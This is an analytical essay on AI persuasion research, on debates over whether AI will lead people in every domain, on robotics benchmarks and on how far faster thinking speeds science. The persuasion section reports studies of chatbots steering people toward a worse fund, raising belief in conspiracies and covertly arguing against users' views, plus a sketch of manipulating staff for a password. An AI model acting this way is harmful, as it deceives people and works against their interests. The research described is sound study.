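The fourth experiment used real money. Participants talked either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, roughly three times as much. The ratio is uncertain, because the canvassers' true effect could be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI was clearly more persuasive.

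Donating up to £1 to a well-known charity hardly goes against a person's self-interest, though. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a test that involved £20.

### A fund that nobody should choose

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) came closer to testing the prediction itself. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot increased the share of people choosing the better fund by over 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and reduced it by almost 30 points when it promoted the worse one. The chatbot was just as influential when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers who were paid to promote a fund also swayed people, but significantly less.

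This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor, though not decisively. The advisers were paid for results, which isn't the same as being trained, and participants had less at stake in choosing a virtual fund than they would with a pension. Those who chose the worse fund had presumably come to believe it was better. Victims of fraud make the same kind of mistake, so it seems fair to say these participants acted against their self-interest. But if the prediction covers only people who know what they are giving up, the experiment doesn't test it. The most relevant human experts may be professional fraudsters, who can spend weeks winning a victim's trust, and it would be hard to run an ethical contest against them.

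Most frauds need false claims, and AI can make these convincingly. In experiments with 3,996 Americans, AI models could substantially raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*). Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies. How well AI deceives people will therefore depend partly on what its developers allow.

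### From bigger models to more facts

Early research suggested that AI had little room to become more persuasive. In 2024, Hackenburg and colleagues had 24 language models write short political messages and found sharply diminishing returns to model size. The best models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth as large. Most of the larger models' advantage came from writing coherently and staying on topic, which left little to improve once a model could do both.

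*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a later experiment in which more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed politics with 19 models. These conversations moved opinions 41% to 52% further than single messages did, so the apparent limit in 2024 was partly a limit on what anyone can do in one short message. Larger models still had an advantage, but each tenfold increase in training computation added only about 1.6 points. Extra training in persuasion and instructions to use plenty of facts both mattered more than size. Tailoring the arguments to the person made little difference.

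In their contest with the AI, the debaters typically took 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, those who made more claims were more persuasive, and it mattered surprisingly little whether the claims were true.

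So the AI's advantage here seems to be mainly speed, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider irrelevant to most real-world tasks. People might catch up by working in teams with simple tools, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind when they made their prediction about forecasting. The debaters couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, but a team with a searchable file of arguments could send far more facts.

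*Just the Facts* seems at first to contradict this explanation. In conversations about conspiracy theories, *Just the Facts* (2026) found that an AI told to be brief used half as many words and a third fewer claims, 17.7 instead of 26.2, and was no less persuasive as far as anyone could tell. But we shouldn't expect a large loss. In the contest with the debaters, going from 37 claims to 12 cost the AI 4.2 points. If persuasion depends on the logarithm of the number of claims, the briefer AI should have lost only

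4.2 × ln(26.2/17.7) / ln(37/12) ≈ 1.5 points.

A loss of this size is barely within the margin of error in *Just the Facts*, so the two results are compatible, but facts may matter more for persuasion in some kinds of conversation than in others.

Facts may also help less when the aim is to get people to do something. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which AI tried to get people to sign real petitions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this work as evidence that changes in attitude and behaviour don't always go together, and that conversations full of facts are less effective at producing political action. For the donation experiment, they told the AI to explain what each donation would achieve.

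If AI persuades mainly by the number of facts it gives, the reader's time limits how persuasive it can be in one conversation. About six replies of 294 words come to nearly 1,800 words, which takes more than seven minutes to read at 240 words a minute. On the same logarithmic curve, three times as many claims would add another 4 points but take 22 minutes to read. A much better persuader would have to find the few facts that matter most to a particular person. Tailoring arguments to the reader has done little so far, but that may be because today's models aren't very good at it.

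People who already agree with a proposal also have less room to move towards it. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed and 3.7 among those who began fairly favourable. Nobody has measured the most that a single conversation can change someone's view. In Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), David Rand, a Cornell professor who has run several of these experiments, mentioned the "upper limit" as a subject for further work.

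### Does it help to know that you are talking to an AI?

The evidence is mixed on whether people resist AI more when they know they are talking to one. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI's opinions were fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it. If this holds for politics, the AI's lead over the debaters might have been larger had participants known which was the AI.

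Telling people that a chatbot is meant to persuade them sometimes reduces its effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), this warning reduced the effect by 6.8 points, with an estimated reduction on all 60 policy issues. People who received the warning also argued back more. But a similar warning made no detectable difference in the conversations about conspiracy theories in *Just the Facts*, or with the bank's chatbot in the experiment with the two funds.

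### One person or a million

Influencing a large group requires only an average effect, which an AI could achieve without precise control of each person. This weakens another argument for a low ceiling, which is that people are too unpredictable, perhaps because of chaos in the brain, for even a superintelligence to control precisely. According to Vanguard, about one in 25 Americans switched their voting intention after talking to a chatbot that argued for the other candidate, as did about one in ten people in Canada and Poland.

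Suppose a million voters have such a conversation, and each has a 4% chance of switching, independently of the others. Nobody can say who will switch, but the expected number is 40,000, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 196.

The total is therefore predictable to within about 1%, even though individual voters aren't. A real election would be less predictable, because a scandal can change many minds at once and the other side can reply, but little of this uncertainty comes from chaos in voters' brains.

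Unpredictability protects a particular individual more than it protects a group. A manipulator who needs one specific official to hand over a password can easily fail. But if any of 300 employees could provide it, and each has an independent 1% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The manipulator can also watch how each person responds and change tactics.

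### Getting people to listen

Experimenters pay people to have these conversations, but a campaign has to win their attention first. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion by an AI that can't choose the subject. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

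Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on a yes-or-no question by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. Measured on a finer scale, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate. The covert result depends on both how convincing the arguments were and how often the subject came up. Few people regularly discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so the small shift doesn't show that covert arguments are weak in themselves.

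A campaign's total influence depends on both of these factors:

votes changed = people contacted × share who reply × chance that a conversation changes a vote.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one American firm sent over 3 million texts before the 2026 midterm elections, leading to about 35,000 conversations. If one in 25 of these changed a vote, that would be 1,400 votes. A chatbot that persuaded everyone who replied would change 35,000, or 25 times as many. But if each text went to a different person, getting everyone to reply would multiply the original 1,400 votes by 86, even if the chatbot were no more convincing. Persuasive skill might also help to get those replies, since the first text is itself an attempt to persuade.

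The cost of reaching people also limits how much money AI can save, even though it can write a reply for almost nothing. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) includes the cost of getting voters to receive a message as well as to accept it. Simon gives the paper's estimate as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with AI, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

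Tadepalli argues that if AI were so persuasive in practice, its effect would have shown in the midterms. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that campaigns spent over $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, mostly for Republicans, and that the Democrats won by a landslide. This is weak evidence about how persuasive AI is in conversation, because the advertisements used AI mainly to make pictures and videos. The Republicans might also have done worse without the advertisements.

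Even successful persuasion mostly wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on opinions was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations. An AI that someone talks to every day could make its case again before the effect faded, but researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations would maintain or increase the effect.

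## Will AI be ahead in every domain or only in some?

AI's lead over people currently varies widely between domains. It is overwhelming in chess, modest in short political conversations and close to zero in forecasting, and the best language models still can't get a robot to load a washing machine. Some researchers expect this uneven, or "jagged", profile to last because they think every intelligence is specialised. Others think a capable enough machine would be better than people at everything except tasks that people already do as well as possible.

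### Squirrels, octopuses and chess players

Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) that humans don't have general-purpose minds and that AIs won't either. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than us at most other things. Kelly thinks the engineer's rule that you can't optimise everything at once applies to minds too, so a mind that does everything will do each task worse than a mind built for that task. He says machines as a group have long been faster and stronger than people, yet no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

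François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, argued in the same period that intelligence depends on its surroundings. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary that intelligence is "situational", with the brain as one part of a system that includes the body, other people and culture. Chollet argued that an octopus is specialised in being an octopus, and a human in being human. He asked whether a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would learn to use its eight limbs, or even survive more than a few days. He also pointed out that the AI of the time was narrow, with one program playing Go and another sorting pictures into 10,000 categories.

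Turing Award winner Yann LeCun calls the generality of human intelligence an illusion. In The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he says that people are bad at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to search through the possible moves. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people. They think our intelligence feels general to us because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

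But if people are poor at chess without noticing it, they may also be poor at many other things, and AI could have a large lead in those too. When Kelly asked in 2017 what evidence there was that humans aren't already at the maximum of intelligence, chess programs had long since provided some for one task.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem assumes

Chollet and LeCun both appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search problems in 1997. It applies to methods that look for the best of a finite set of options by trying them one at a time, without repeats. If you average over every possible way of assigning scores to the options, weighting each equally, every method does only as well as picking options at random.

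Coin tosses show why. Three tosses can come out in eight ways, and you can use a rule to guess the third from the first two. If the first two were both heads, the sequence is either HHH or HHT, so any guess is right in one case and wrong in the other. The same is true of the other three beginnings, so every rule is right in exactly four of the eight cases. Even seeing 999 heads in a row would not help you predict the thousandth toss.

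This depends on giving every sequence the same weight. In the real world, a coin that has landed heads 999 times in a row probably has heads on both sides. Yudkowsky made this reply to Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He uses a rule named after Laplace, which starts out knowing nothing about the coin. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss a chance of heads of

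(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After four heads and no tails, for example, the chance is 5/6.

Over a thousand tosses of a coin that always lands heads, Laplace's rule has an average Brier score of about 0.0006, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the coin is fair, chance sometimes moves the rule's predictions away from 50%, and it scores about 0.2513, slightly worse than 0.25. Learning from past tosses therefore improves the score by 0.249 when there is a pattern and worsens it by 0.0013 when there isn't. An average over all possible sequences hides this improvement because nearly all of them look like tosses of a fair coin.

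Some rules are more general than others. A rule that always gives a 73% chance of heads works for only one kind of coin, while Laplace's rule works for a coin with any fixed bias. A person can also notice that a sequence keeps repeating HTT, where Laplace's rule would only give an estimate that a third of the tosses are heads. People also solve a much broader range of problems than an octopus does. Yudkowsky adds that people can walk on the Moon, although they didn't evolve there, because what they learned about physics on Earth still holds.

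The theorem rules out a mind that beats every rival on all conceivable problems, including those with no pattern to find. One mind could still be better than people at both medicine and plumbing, because the human body and a house's pipes are full of patterns.

### Does a specialist always win?

Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument. A system that divides limited resources among many tasks has less for each, and learning one task can make it worse at another. They cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which made dramatic gains by concentrating on one scientific problem. They conclude that we shouldn't use the same AI to predict protein shapes and fold laundry.

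A general system may still be able to match specialists if it has enough computing. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing adds one equal step of ability, and a general system divides its computing equally among 100 unrelated tasks. On each task it would be two steps behind a specialist with the same total computing. It would catch up with 100 times as much computing, or with less if the tasks had something in common, because what it learned from one would help with others.

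More importantly, this argument is only about how machines compare with one another. A general AI could be worse than AlphaFold at predicting protein shapes and still be far better than any person. It could also run AlphaFold, as biologists do. Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues accept that a large model can contain specialised parts and send each question to the right one. Although they object to the word "general", they propose that the field aim for a system that can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and they would measure it by how fast it learns.

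In December 2025, Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis calls a system general if it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains and large AI models both come close to this, though he accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. He finds it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess and the 747.

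Goldfeder and colleagues answer that with finite time and memory, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is true, but most of those problems are of no interest to anyone, so being unable to handle them is little loss. For example, a rule that takes ten yes-or-no facts and gives a yes-or-no answer has to cover 1,024 combinations of facts, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, or about 10³⁰⁸. Nearly all of them can be learned only by memorising the answers one by one.

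Hassabis and LeCun disagreed less about the AI systems of the time. Fortune (2026) reports that in January Hassabis called them "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence, and that LeCun didn't think large language models would lead to it.

### Could people understand anything a machine can?

The physicist David Deutsch thinks people are universal explainers, who can understand anything that can be understood. If he is right, no machine could have a kind of understanding that is closed to us. Any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can, given enough time and memory, and he thinks the same is true of brains. If a machine's mind were better than ours only in speed and memory, we could make up the difference with computers, much as people have long done with pencil and paper.

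In practice, "enough time" can be longer than a human lifetime. Suppose a chess engine carries out ten billion simple operations a second. Someone working through them by hand at one a second would need 317 years to reproduce one second of the engine's computation, and might still not know why the move was good. A computer could do the work instead, but the person still wouldn't understand the answer.

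The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a similar case. Just reading the 17 million lines of the Lean version, at one line a second for eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. Mathematicians may well find a much shorter explanation, as they often have for other long proofs. But some truths may have no explanation short enough for a person to understand.

In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host raised two more objections with Deutsch: a brain's speed and memory can't easily be increased, and people already seem to differ in what they can explain. More than a fifth of Americans scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, a level that includes people who can't add up a bank deposit slip. It is hard to believe that everyone at that level could invent an algorithm for a quantum computer if they wanted to. Deutsch attributes most of these differences to people's ideas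 and interests, but nobody has shown that teaching could remove them.

Even if Deutsch is right, that would do little to limit AI's lead. Speed and memory help with almost every intellectual task, so a machine that was as universal as people and had far more of both would be ahead in nearly every domain. It could do a year's worth of human thinking in a minute, and we would then need a long time to understand what it had found.

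### A language model in a robot's body

Researchers can't test Chollet's question about the octopus on people, but they have run a similar test on AI. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), nine language models each controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then had ten scored attempts per task in new rooms with different lighting and layouts.

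On a humanoid robot benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Astra always succeeded at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. All nine models walked the robot to its goal every time without moving any packages on the way. But in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, they got only five dishes into the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, adds that whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had squeezed it between its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers. In a separate test with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although they knew it was fragile.

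These failures are partly due to how the models control the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to move a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a separate program trained to control movement. Laurente-Ticong describes a Robocurve experiment in which Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. With better control software, the same model succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts and typically took 4 minutes.

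The ranking of robot-control systems counts against Kelly's rule that specialists win. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that general language models now hold the top two places in the company's index, ahead of every system designed only for robots. Across 21 language models, those better at coding were usually better at controlling robots too (rank correlation 0.81). This suggests that the two skills have a lot in common, which isn't surprising since the models control the robots by writing code.

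Specialisation may still explain part of the result. Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores would predict, which makes its odds of outscoring a given rival about nine times higher than predicted. Playground believes that AI companies have begun to train their general models specifically for robots, though the public results can't confirm this. If so, the best robot controller is a general model with specialised training, which partly supports both sides of the argument.

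The best language model still does poorly at hard physical tasks. Playground reports that, on real robots, it completes one in ten of the hardest tasks in one set, and that each completed task takes about half an hour and $115 of computing.

### Uneven at research too

AI is also uneven at work that needs no body. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish, without help, the tasks its researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The table shows some of the rates by type of task. The rates for technical questions and environments come from the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

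| Type of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

A low success rate doesn't necessarily mean that people are better at the task, because people also fail and OpenAI doesn't report how often they succeed. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, so if they trust them with harder work as the models improve, the rates will understate the progress. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the company's newest model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

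OpenAI's researchers think people are still better at judging which ideas are worth pursuing. They credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The exceptions came from researchers on the first stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra, some of whom had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. This is weaker evidence than a test, because the researchers were judging their own contribution. One was confident of having better judgment than the AI, but had no confidence that this would last.

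### Why some skills come first

AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer. A proof assistant can check a model's proof at once, so the model can try again and learn from its mistakes. Nobody can check so quickly whether a research idea was worth a year's work. But easy checking can't be the whole explanation, because computers can also test code, yet OpenAI's agents do badly at some kinds of programming. Code that serves millions of users has to work with much other software and stay fast under heavy load, which a simple test may not show. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also mentions work that looked finished but contained mistakes that people had to work hard to correct.

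AI's lead in a domain also depends on how easily it can practise there. AlphaZero could practise easily because a simulated board game is exactly like a real one, whereas simulated floors differ from real ones. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a robot that could walk on almost every surface but tripped on an unusually rough carpet, so its makers bought a lot of carpets.

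Much of the data needed for language models already existed because people had been writing things down for centuries, but nobody had recorded the finger movements of billions of people loading dishwashers. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck* reports that a Chinese company founded in February now has over a million hours of such data, and pays people about $12 for each usable hour of housework. A person would need about 73 million hours to read the text used to train Chinchilla. That many hours of housework would cost nearly $900 million at the same rate, which large AI companies could afford. The comparison is rough, because an hour of housework may teach a model more or less than an hour of reading.

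A robot's body sometimes limits what it can do, and a good way to check is to have a person control the same robot remotely. In 2024, Tesla's humanoid robots served drinks at a party, but Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) says that people were apparently operating them. If so, the robots' software, not their hands, kept them from serving drinks on their own. Speed is another problem. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* notes that the first GPT-6 Astra had to stop for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, which is too slow to catch a falling glass.

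### Gaps that close and gaps that last

If a gap comes from too little practice, data or speed, it can close quickly once someone pays to fix it. A roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* had expected robots to need a sense of touch to insert a key or spread peanut butter, two of the tasks in his test. Within months, Physical Intelligence's robots could do both with cameras alone, after learning from more demonstrations. A person typically guides the robot through a task hundreds of times.

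Precision in general is another example. When GPT-6 Astra briefly led a set of 42 simulated robot tasks this autumn, it did very well at tasks that needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number, but struggled with precise movements, such as putting tubes into a rack. The specialised robot models had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. According to Playground, the best system's results on precision tasks showed no measurable progress in the year to August 2026, a plateau that could easily have been mistaken for a limit. In the next three months, the best system's odds of beating a given rival on those tasks rose 21-fold.

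It is much harder to say when the remaining gaps will close. Playground calculates that if progress continues at the pace it has had since September, the best system will complete about nine in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks within a year. At the average pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter. Understanding AI expects robots to take many years, perhaps decades, to match human workers. A robot also has to work for hours without breaking down or hurting anyone, and a better language model solves only part of that problem.

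More training can't raise low ceilings on performance, however, such as the one in tic-tac-toe. So AI could eventually be at least as good as people at every task but far ahead in only some. Mowshowitz's exception for work that inherently calls for a human could last too, because someone who wants a friend's opinion won't be satisfied with a better one from a machine.

People may also stay ahead where they know things nobody has written down. For example, your sister may remember what frightened you when you were six, though she could tell an AI in a sentence.

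## How much does better thinking speed up science and engineering?

A machine can be far better than people at the thinking in a project and still finish only a little sooner. A biologist who knows exactly which experiment to run still has to wait for the cells to grow. Economists call the extra output from one more worker, with the same land and tools, the marginal return to labour. Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) extends this idea to the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more someone achieves when intelligence increases and everything else stays the same. These returns can be very low. Amodei compares this to an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little from more pilots.

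### What a million geniuses would wait for

Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to work in biology, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks it would be equally wrong to expect them to transform the world within days and to expect them to add very little.

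Amodei lists five things that would hold AIs back. Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Chaotic systems stay unpredictable. Human laws and habits slow progress, and Amodei wouldn't want an AI to ignore them. Finally, no AI can break the laws of physics.

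Most of these limits can loosen over time. Geniuses who lack data can design a bigger accelerator, and those waiting for animal experiments can look for a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. Amodei therefore expects the limits to hold intelligence back badly at first, then less as it is used to find more ways around them.

### Ten years of work, four of them waiting

A rule from computing shows how much a wait can matter. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part contributes to the total time. If a share p of the job becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

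1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose a ten-year research project is 60% thinking and 40% waiting for experiments.

| Speed of thinking | Time spent thinking | Time spent waiting | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6 years | 4 years | 10 years |
| 10 times human | 7 months | 4 years | 4.6 years |
| 100 times human | 3 weeks | 4 years | just over 4 years |
| A million times human | 3 minutes | 4 years | 4 years |

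The first tenfold increase in thinking speed saves more than five years. Any further increase, even to infinitely fast thinking, saves at most another seven months. Better thinking can never make the project more than 2.5 times faster.

### Why the four years can shrink

Amdahl's law assumes the time spent waiting for experiments stays the same, but a better thinker might shorten it by planning the experiments differently. Suppose a team has 256 chemicals and knows that exactly one of them kills a parasite. It can test mixtures, and each test takes six months. The obvious plan is to mix half the chemicals, see whether the mixture works, and keep halving the group that must contain the right one. That takes eight tests in a row, or four years.

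A better planner numbers the chemicals from 0 to 255 in binary, so that each has a code of eight ones and zeros. The team makes eight mixtures, one for each place in the code, and each mixture contains every chemical with a 1 in that place. All eight tests can run at once, and together their results give the code of the right chemical. The wait falls from four years to six months without any extra tests. If the thinking takes no time, the whole project is 20 times faster than before.

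This works only because no test depends on another's result. Simulation can sometimes replace experiments. AlphaFold, for example, now predicts many protein shapes that used to take months of laboratory work to determine.

Better ideas can also make an experiment smaller. A drug trial needs enough patients to tell a real effect from luck. By a common rule of thumb, each of its two groups needs about

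16 × p(1 − p) / d²

patients, where d is the difference in recovery rates and p is the average of the two. A drug that raises recovery from 50% to 55% needs about 1,600 patients in each group. One that raises it from 50% to 90% needs about 21. Amodei thinks much of the slowness of trials comes from testing drugs that barely work. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough.

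But small trials can miss rare side effects. To be 95% sure of seeing even one case of a side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000, researchers need about 30,000 patients, however well the drug works. Some effects also take years to appear. Amodei thinks AI could help to double the human lifespan within a decade, but he admits that we might not know by then whether it had worked. To find out sooner, researchers would need a measurement, perhaps of the blood, that reliably shows how fast a person is ageing.

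### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei estimates that AI could achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would have achieved in 50 to 100. He argues that more than half of progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

He thinks these discoveries depend mainly on talent, because the same few researchers tend to make them, often on small budgets, and many could have come years earlier. His main example is CRISPR, a defence system in bacteria. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

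It's unclear how much better thinking would have sped up the development of CRISPR gene editing. Biologists noticed CRISPR's repeated stretches of DNA in 1987, but they didn't know what these were for until about 2005, when databases held enough virus DNA to show that bacteria had been storing pieces of it. A cleverer biologist in 1990 would have lacked that evidence, so part of the 25 years between the first observation and gene editing was a wait for data. Repeated success by the same scientists is also ambiguous evidence that better thinking speeds up science, since one big discovery brings money and good colleagues that help with the next.

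Amodei's tenfold speed-up is consistent with Amdahl's law even if experiments take up 40% of the time, because the law limits how soon a project can finish, while Amodei is talking about how many finish each year. Suppose each major discovery takes ten years, four of them in the laboratory, and biologists complete one a year. Ten projects must then be under way at any time, four of them in the laboratory. If thinking took no time, each project would last four years, and biologists could complete ten a year by running 40 at once. They would need ten times as much laboratory space, unless better planning reduced the number of experiments.

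The estimate also assumes that the rest of biology speeds up as much as the major discoveries do. If the major discoveries account for half of all progress and come ten times as often, while the other half continues at its old pace, progress as a whole is only 5.5 times faster. Amodei thinks most of the rest follows from the major discoveries, which is plausible for new tools but less so for work such as training surgeons.

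He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical about 100 years in one. These views are compatible if some delay is unavoidable, even though 1,000 years in ten is also a hundredfold speed-up. Four years of experiments that must be done in sequence can fit into a decade, alongside any amount of other work, but not into a year.

### Does this underrate superintelligence?

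Some people who take superintelligence seriously think Amodei greatly underestimates what it could do. In April 2026 one critic argued that he probably doesn't believe in superintelligence, if the word means a mind whose extra intelligence gives it large new powers over the world. Human brains all run on about 20 watts but differ enormously in what they can do, which suggests that even the best are far from any limit. Scientific institutions have also been slow to work out how some common illnesses spread. If people miss so much, a much better mind should find ways past many obstacles that look fixed to us.

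Others replied that a country of geniuses already fits the usual definitions of superintelligence, including Bostrom's, and that Amodei just expects it to change the world more slowly. He made a similar point in an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, where he spoke of diminishing returns to intelligence. He doubted that a "Machine God" would achieve much more in biology than 100 million geniuses, because at some point you have to try things and see what happens.

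Part of the disagreement is about what people would allow. Amodei told Douthat that an AI with no need to care about humans might build its own factories and society on Mars, but that there is a limit to how fast AI could humanely change human society. His estimate is therefore partly a forecast about laws, habits and consent, and showing that a superintelligence could go faster if nobody objected wouldn't refute it.

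A better criticism is that his essay describes ten years in which AI stays only somewhat smarter than the best people. Amodei says in a footnote that he expects AI to help build better AI, but that other limits would keep the effect smaller than one might imagine. His critics answer that a much smarter AI would work on those limits. It might, for example, build robots to run the laboratories. A technician works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so robots that never stopped could do about four times as much with the same equipment. That is a large effect for the essay to leave out, although today's robots are too clumsy for much of this work and the cells wouldn't divide any faster.

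Some critics go further and ask why a superintelligence would need many experiments at all, since the known laws of physics would fit on a postcard. It would need observations to learn facts that can't be worked out from those laws alone, such as which proteins a dog's liver makes or what 200 people think of a swimming pool. It would probably need far fewer than we do, but nobody knows how many fewer.

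The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument about learning from practice. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the two decades that self-driving cars needed. The project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. It concludes that self-driving cars took two decades because those systems learned inefficiently from data, not because learning can't be faster. It sees no reason why AI's learning efficiency should stop improving at the human level, especially as people differ so much in how many examples they need. A company whose chatbot has a few hundred million conversations a day might eventually learn a lot of social science from them.

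The comparison with a teenager learning to drive suggests that AI's current learning speed isn't a fixed limit, though it is slightly unfair because the teenager has spent 16 years seeing, moving and crossing roads before the first lesson. Even an AI that learned a thousand times more from each patient would need a first patient to try a new drug, and would have to wait to see what happened.

### AI research as a test case

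AI research should be one of the easiest sciences for AI to speed up. The experiments run on computers rather than on patients or animals, and AI companies can use their newest models before anyone else. But researchers still have to wait for training runs and compete for chips. In *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026), Hassabis says that a shortage of memory chips was limiting how fast AI could grow, and that "it'll probably be something else tomorrow".

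Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own work. AI was writing more than 75% of the company's production code, according to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The share of code changes that researchers handed over entirely to an agent had risen from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, but the other 88% or so still needed a person's edits. People also remained central to choosing directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong.

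The company also tracks its models with an index of 92 tests. From April the index rose by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30% increase in pace was not statistically significant. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power. Even if the 30% speed-up is real, Amdahl's law implies that AI could have produced it by removing just under a quarter of the work and leaving the rest unchanged.

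Google's leaders have given a different account. The same week, co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors and that the company was getting onto a path of recursive self-improvement. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over from Hassabis as head of the lab in August, called this kind of self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) adds that he credited it with faster releases and better performance.

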